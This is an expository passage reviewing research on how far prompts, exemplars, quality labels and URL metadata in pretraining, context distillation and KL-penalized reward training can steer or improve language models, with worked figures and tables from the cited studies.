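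Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated parts of this with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found almost the same average similarity between responses from the same model, 0.805, but they dispute what it means, because two responses to one request share a subject, length and tone, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original data. Some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

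They also had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and a weaver in 13.6%. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, so the two-cluster description was wrong, but this pattern is hardly better for anyone who wants variety.

Neither set of figures shows that people would do better. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and human writers might choose that comparison nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check by collecting human responses, but suspected that most of the people they paid had used a language model. Similar answers from released models also don't show how much of the similarity post-training caused. The earlier comparison of OLMo's training stages is better evidence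 of that, because the differences between kinds of story shrank as post-training went on.

Prompts can shift the default somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that cast the model as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". With that phrase, one model's responses varied in 28.9 independent directions, up from 17.4. Among responses with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of responses with no identifiable idea roughly doubled. The increase in variety was clearer in the models' wording than in their ideas, and nobody judged the quality of the metaphors.

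The experiment did not include exemplars. They might work better, since with a sample the prompt writer can show an unusual image instead of only asking for one. They might also replace one default with another, as in the planted-answer experiments, where showing Claude a working program sometimes led it to write that program 50 times.

### What a prefix can do to a network

Mathematical work on prompting gives some of these limits a firmer basis. For each position i in the text, an attention head inside a model assigns every earlier position j a weight A_ij, and the weights sum to one. Starting from this, Petrov and colleagues studied what happens when someone puts a learned prefix in front of the text. The prefix consists of numbers that an optimiser can choose freely, so it can do anything that a prompt made of words can do, and more.

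Within a given layer, a prefix takes some attention for itself and scales down the rest equally:

A′_ij = A_ij × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

If a word gave 60% of its attention to one neighbour and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half of the word's attention, the neighbours get 30% and 15%. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix also shifts the layer's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the text. Fine-tuning can make the word attend mainly to the second neighbour.

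Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small networks. The table gives accuracy on the target task with a learned prefix and with changed weights, where they reported both.

| What the network had learned | Target task | Learned prefix | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 85% |
| Sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | Sorting up | 95% | |
| The same four tasks | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% | |
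| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92% |

The network trained on four tasks had no indication of which one to perform, so without a prefix it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix made it perform one reliably, much as an exemplar is supposed to make a model continue as an expert would. A prefix could even combine two skills the network already had, but it could not teach the network to count, although a change to the weights with the same number of adjustable values could.

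These results fit the view that prompting brings out ability more than it adds it, but the proof is narrower than the experiments might suggest, because the equation holds only within one layer. A prefix that changes the first layer's output also changes the second layer's input, and therefore the second layer's attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes, especially long ones, considerably change attention patterns in large language models. Prefixes still performed poorly there, so fixed attention may not be the main reason for their weakness. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found apply to large models, which have learned many more skills that a prompt could combine.

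Bayesian inference also limits what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a predictor trained on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. No sequence of flips in the prompt can make it predict as if there were only two kinds of coin, landing heads 20% or 80% of the time. A sequence of mostly heads suggests a coin biased toward heads, a balanced one suggests a fair coin, and none suggests both 20% and 80% while ruling out the values between them. Freely chosen numbers in place of flips improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal. Further training can directly change the probabilities the predictor starts with.

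### Can the right prompt make a model do anything?

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. They showed that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any function a computer can compute, given the right prompt and without any change to its weights.

The proof constructs the transformer. Its prompts are programs in a tiny language with instructions to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes each step into its output so it can later work out the state of the tape. After the program halts, the transformer writes the answer. The system needs only 23 kinds of token.

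The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. Qiu and colleagues show that a transformer can be constructed that will do anything with the right prompt. The only skill it needs is following written instructions exactly, which it already has, so a prompt never has to give it a new attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues show that particular transformers can't do some tasks, whatever the prompt. Their network had learned only to sort in ascending order, so it had no general skill that a prompt could redirect.

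The construction depends on intermediate steps, without which transformers of this kind can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It also needs arithmetic whose precision grows with the length of the computation, and the proof gives no reason to think that training on ordinary text would produce such a network. Current reasoning models probably lie between the two cases. They follow unfamiliar written procedures fairly well, so an example that spells out a new method can give them that method, as long as they can carry out each step. An example that shows only a brilliant result doesn't give them a procedure to follow.

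Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. As the prompt grows, the model's responses to different questions become more alike, and with an extremely long prompt it gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues say this doesn't conflict with the universal transformer because Qiu and colleagues built it specially. It probably avoids the limit mainly because its attention can pick out one position however long the text is, whereas ordinary attention spreads out, and because it can work through intermediate steps before answering.

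Part of the new theory is a counting argument. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are T^k prompts of length k and T^L answers of length L, so short prompts can't select every long answer. This limit isn't very restrictive, because most of those answers are gibberish, and someone who wants a good essay needs only one of the many good ones to become likely.

They also prove that finding the best prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, which matters more in practice. A method guaranteed to find it quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Many searches for a merely good prompt still succeed. But if every exemplar someone tries fails to bring out a skill, the model may lack the skill, or the person may not have found the right exemplar.

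## Can training make the effect stronger or permanent?

A person who can only write prompts has to find an example that works, and the model has to infer the author's skill from it. A developer who controls the training can avoid both problems. The developer can label the training documents by quality or source, so that the model learns what kind of text follows each label. The developer can also train the model to behave without an example as it previously did only with one.

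### Teaching a model what a label means

In the earlier invented example, the phrase "written by an expert" barely raised expected success because it was only slightly more common above expert work than above ordinary work. If developers made a label 50 times as common above expert work as above ordinary work in the training data, using that label in a prompt would raise expected success from 32.5% to 66%, by the same arithmetic.

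*CTRL* (2019) describes an early model of this kind. Each training text began with a control code, so the model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c. According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the model had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes. Users could follow the code for reviews with a high or low rating. But that rating records how much the reviewer liked the product, so a very well-written review can have a low rating.

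Reward-conditioned models use labels for the quality of the text itself. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such methods, Quark and Chain of Hindsight. Both add quality measurements to the text during post-training, and users can then ask for good output by putting a high score in the prompt.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A reward model scored the training text by how well it matched human preferences, and the language model learned to predict text given its score. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even when prompts were designed to provoke it, without hurting performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, possibly because the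 model learned to predict bad text only after a low score and so never had to unlearn anything.

### Web addresses as labels

Scoring billions of documents takes a lot of compute, but most web text already comes with a URL, which gives some indication of the text's quality. Gao and colleagues' method, MeCo, uses these URLs in two stages.

1. For the first 90% of training, the website's address appears before each document. The model learns to predict the document but not the address, since training on the address as well slightly lowered later scores.
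2. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without addresses, so that it also works on ordinary prompts.

The second stage is essential, because a model that saw addresses throughout its training averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the prompt had no address, compared with 55.7 for a model with ordinary training. MeCo averaged 56.7, which matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. These models had 1.6 billion parameters, and each test prompt included five examples.

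Gao and colleagues then added a suitable web address to each test prompt, such as an invented one for a website of fact quizzes. The ordinary model's average barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8, while MeCo's rose from 56.7 to 57.2. That half-point gain is small, and the researchers trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary training run three times with different text, the average varied by about 0.1, but complete runs could easily vary more.

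The address had a larger effect when the prompt contained no examples.

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 69.6 |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 66.7 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 70.7 |

With five examples and no address, MeCo scored 63.8 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The trivia site's address, only a few tokens long, therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the gain that five examples did. The address may have helped by identifying the task rather than by signalling quality, since a trivia site contains short questions with short factual answers.

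Training with addresses also made it easier to avoid offensive text. Gao and colleagues had the models write 4,096 passages, with either no prompt or Wikipedia's address as the prompt, and used a classifier to score their toxicity. The address reduced toxicity in both models, but more in MeCo. The ordinary model had evidently learned something about Wikipedia's address just from seeing it mentioned in web pages.

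Another experiment replaced each site's address in training with a fixed random string. This model also averaged 56.7 without an address in the prompt. The general improvement therefore depended on learning which documents came from the same site, not on the words in the address. Steering with an invented address does depend on the words, because the model has never seen the site and has no other information about it.

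### Labels written by a model

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels to improve a model's ability rather than to prevent bad text. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and concision. The Qwen3 model also gave an overall grade and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. They converted the overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label before the document.

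They took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and used the method to train it on roughly 106 billion more. In the main version, only two collections of mathematics and code, about 15% of the available text, had labels. The table shows results without examples in the prompt for three of the eight tests, along with the average across all eight.

| Training and label in the prompt | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Code (HumanEval) | Average |
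|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 46.8 |
| Labelled training, no label | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 46.8 |
| "Low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 46.6 |
| "Medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| "Medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| "Medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| "High" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 51.7 |

Without a label in the prompt, the model was no better on average than one with ordinary training. The mixture formula suggests why, if we substitute the label for the author's skill. Labelled training teaches the model how each grade of text continues, but a request without a label still gets a blend of all the grades. A developer could make the gain automatic by inserting the label before every request, out of the user's sight.

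Cui and colleagues chose "medium-high" after seeing these scores, and picking the best of five results tends to overstate a gain. The bias is probably small here, because they gave the ordinary model the same choice of labels, and a user who had picked "high" in advance would still have gained 4.9 points.

It is unclear whether the labels conveyed quality at all. Only the two selected collections had labels, so any label, even "low", also indicated that the text came from one of them. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the "low" label raised the score from 52.1 to 61.5, as much as any other label did, which quality can't explain. But on school mathematics, "low" reduced the score by almost 10 points and "high" raised it by 13, which is much more consistent with the labels conveying quality.

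Cui and colleagues also tried labelling every document, which would remove this ambiguity. The average score was 53.2, but most of the gain came from school mathematics, where the score rose to 68.5 and the training text included the test's practice problems. On the other seven tests, the average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 when only the two collections had labels. Cui and colleagues suggest that labels on general web text may also have been less accurate.

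The "high" label did worse than "medium-high" partly because the grading suited prose better than code. A label leads the model to produce what the grader rewarded, which may not be what the user needs. In a separate experiment with a collection of code, only about 3.5% of the programs earned the top grade, and many of these were formulaic. Asked for "high" code, the model wrote longer programs and more often relied on external software that the test system didn't have. On the original version of MBPP, it also replaced the required function names with more descriptive ones in 58% of programs. Nearly all of those programs failed, though many of their methods may have been correct. The researchers therefore added the first line of the function to the prompt, and all the MBPP scores given here come from that version.

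Full critiques worked better than single labels. The model trained on critiques averaged 55.7 when the prompt began with a critique describing excellent work. The researchers tried up to 50 critiques, including very short ones such as "High quality content", and kept the best, so luck probably contributed more here than with five labels. The same selection process raised the ordinary model's score from 46.8 to 49.6. Praise in the prompt may therefore help a model even without special training, but the ordinary model gained less than half as much as the one trained on critiques.

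Labels also let developers keep weak documents they might otherwise discard. Using a labelled collection of mathematics, Cui and colleagues got better results from training on the top two or three grades than on the top grade alone. With long training, the model trained only on the top grade got worse, apparently because training repeated the same small set of documents too many times.

The method still helped in much larger training runs, with some exceptions. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematics. Its school mathematics score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 with ordinary training and to 87.5 with labels, so the labels reduced the loss but did not prevent it. In supervised fine-tuning, where developers had already selected the data carefully, labels raised average scores by only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

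### Do quality scores speed up learning?

Two studies from the Swiss university EPFL seem to disagree about whether training with quality scores helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 46.6 for training with quality scores. Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that quality scores did help. The model trained with them reached the ordinary model's final level after only 60 billion tokens and finished at 47.3.

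The two studies differ in how finely they divided the scores. The earlier study rounded each score to a whole number, and since the collection had already excluded documents scoring below 3, almost every label was a 3, 4 or 5. The later study kept another digit, giving labels from about 25 to 50. Like the earlier study, it found no benefit from rounded scores. The gain from finer scores was only 0.6 points, and it comes from comparing the average of three training runs with apparently just one run of the ordinary model.

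These experiments tested models on prompts without a label, whereas Cui and colleagues' gains came from supplying one. When the earlier EPFL study put the top quality score in the prompt, the average rose only from 46.6 to 47.0. This gain was probably much smaller than Cui and colleagues' partly because the educational collection contained few bad documents, so the labels mostly separated good text from slightly better text. The same EPFL study also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because it used different data, models and testing software.

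Labels can also have drawbacks. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar combined five choices between two sets of rules, giving 32 grammars. For half of the training strings, labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new, unlabelled string and checked whether it completed the string grammatically.

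| Choices revealed in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts in the table. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same mixture formula. Labels make it easier for a model to learn how each kind of text continues, but they give it less practice at inferring which kind of text a prompt is. Long prompts make that inference easy, and on those prompts the models trained with labels do about as well as the others or slightly better.

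If real text behaves the same way, a model trained with quality labels could respond worse to a short example than an ordinary model would. The first EPFL study gives this some support, since training with addresses helped when the prompt contained five examples but made almost no difference when it contained none. However, Higuchi and colleagues' models predicted the next symbol equally well, even at the fifth position, whether or not they had trained with labels. The models trained with labels would probably have done worse at this if they had completely failed to recognise the grammar, so part of the problem may be how they generated whole strings.

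### Copying a prompt's effect into the weights

Labelled training still requires a label in the prompt. Context distillation avoids this by training a model to behave as if a particular prompt were always present. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues began with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant was helpful and polite. The prompt made their base models behave more like that assistant but took up space and computing time in every request.

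To distil a prompt C, the developer runs the original model with C and records the probabilities it gives to each next token. A copy of the model then trains to produce the same probabilities without C. The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(· | C, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, x is the rest of the text, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the invented example, a model perfectly distilled from four exemplars would succeed 77% of the time on a bare request.

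Askell and colleagues found that distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations. Distillation teaches a model how the conversations would change its response to other prompts, which is the purpose of an exemplar, while fine-tuning teaches it to expect more text with similar subjects and phrasing.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a distilled model can, in theory, do no better than the original model with its prompt, and adds that distillation may make the output less varied. A prompt's bad effects would carry over as well. Askell and colleagues' prompt made small models worse at language and coding tests, though it had little effect on large ones. Hu and colleagues' PRISM worked around this problem by distilling personas only where they improved the answer.

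The limit is less restrictive when the prompt contains information the model lacks. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes distilling an expert grader's comments into a weaker grading model. The weaker model read the comments and wrote its own assessments. The researchers discarded any that mentioned the comments and trained the model on the rest. This closed about 80% of the performance gap, and the comments alone worked as well as the expert's full reasoning and scores. Distillation added the expert's standards to the model's weights, which examples of the model's own work could not have done.

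### Training on the best outputs

A developer can also have a model write many answers, keep only the good ones, and fine-tune the model on them. If b(y) is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other, the answers that remain follow the distribution

p(y) = p₀(y) b(y) / Z

where Z is the share of answers that pass, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Good answers keep their relative probabilities and bad ones disappear. An answer that the model never writes can't enter the selection, however good it would have been. Fine-tuning on acclaimed authors' books doesn't have this restriction, because people wrote the text.

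Reinforcement learning replaces the simple pass or fail with a numerical reward. The developer usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and maximises

J(θ) = E[r(y)] − β D_KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of the model's own answers, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), the researchers show that the ideal result is

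p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

so each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The proof is short. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into

J(θ) = β log Z − β D_KL(p_θ ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence in the second term is smallest when p_θ equals p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an AI agent's whole sequence of steps.

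The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence from the prompt. An exemplar reweights the possible continuations in one conversation, while reward training reweights them in every conversation. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training mainly changes the prior.

The effect of training depends heavily on what the developer rewards. The table compares rewarding expert-like work with rewarding correct answers for the invented base model, which starts with a 5% chance of continuing as an expert. In each case, the rewarded output earns 1, everything else earns 0, and training is assumed to reach the ideal result.

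| β | Odds multiplied by | Success when expert-like work earns the reward | Success when correct answers earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 36% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 44% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 67% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 74% | 99% |

Rewarding expert-like work has the same 80% ceiling as exemplars, because it only selects which author the model imitates. Rewarding correct answers can exceed that ceiling because it also selects among the expert's own attempts. It can favor a correct answer that was originally less common than a particular mistake, which a low sampling temperature can't do. These figures apply to problems whose answers the developer can check during training. The formula doesn't determine how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

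The change lasts until the model is trained further, but the prompt can still counteract it. At β = 0.2 in the third column, the probability that the author is an expert is 89%. Three flawed exemplars, each four times as likely to come from an ordinary author as from an expert, would reduce it to 11%. The training on planted errors described earlier addresses this weakness.

The penalty for drift helps keep the model's answers varied. Without it, the ideal model would put all its probability on whichever answer earns the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward perfectly matched human preferences, and they cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summaries, stories and code. This concentration on one answer may be one reason post-trained models give such similar answers, though real training includes some protection against it.

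*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in practice, explicit penalties on drift often make little difference compared with stopping the training early. For the same amount of drift, they can raise the reward model's score without improving what the developer wanted. The reward model only approximates people's judgments, and those judgments conflict. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of human raters agreed on which text was better 68% and 72% of the time. For work such as prose, which has no correct answer to check against, reward training makes one group's taste the default for everyone.

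### Does reward training add ability?

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more reliably. The reweighting formula gives only weak support to the second view. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, but language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the formula rules out very few answers.

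In practice, training can reward a good answer only after the model has produced one. Suppose the model would write a correct proof once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the ideal trained model would write it 99.8% of the time, but 10,000 attempts during training would have only a 1% chance of producing it at least once. Training might still get there in stages if success on easier problems makes the steps of the harder proof more likely.

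Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it is fair to say that training brought out an ability the model already had, and a good example in the prompt might have partly done the same. A skill that the base model would need a billion attempts to show is also technically latent, but knowing that doesn't help anyone write a prompt.
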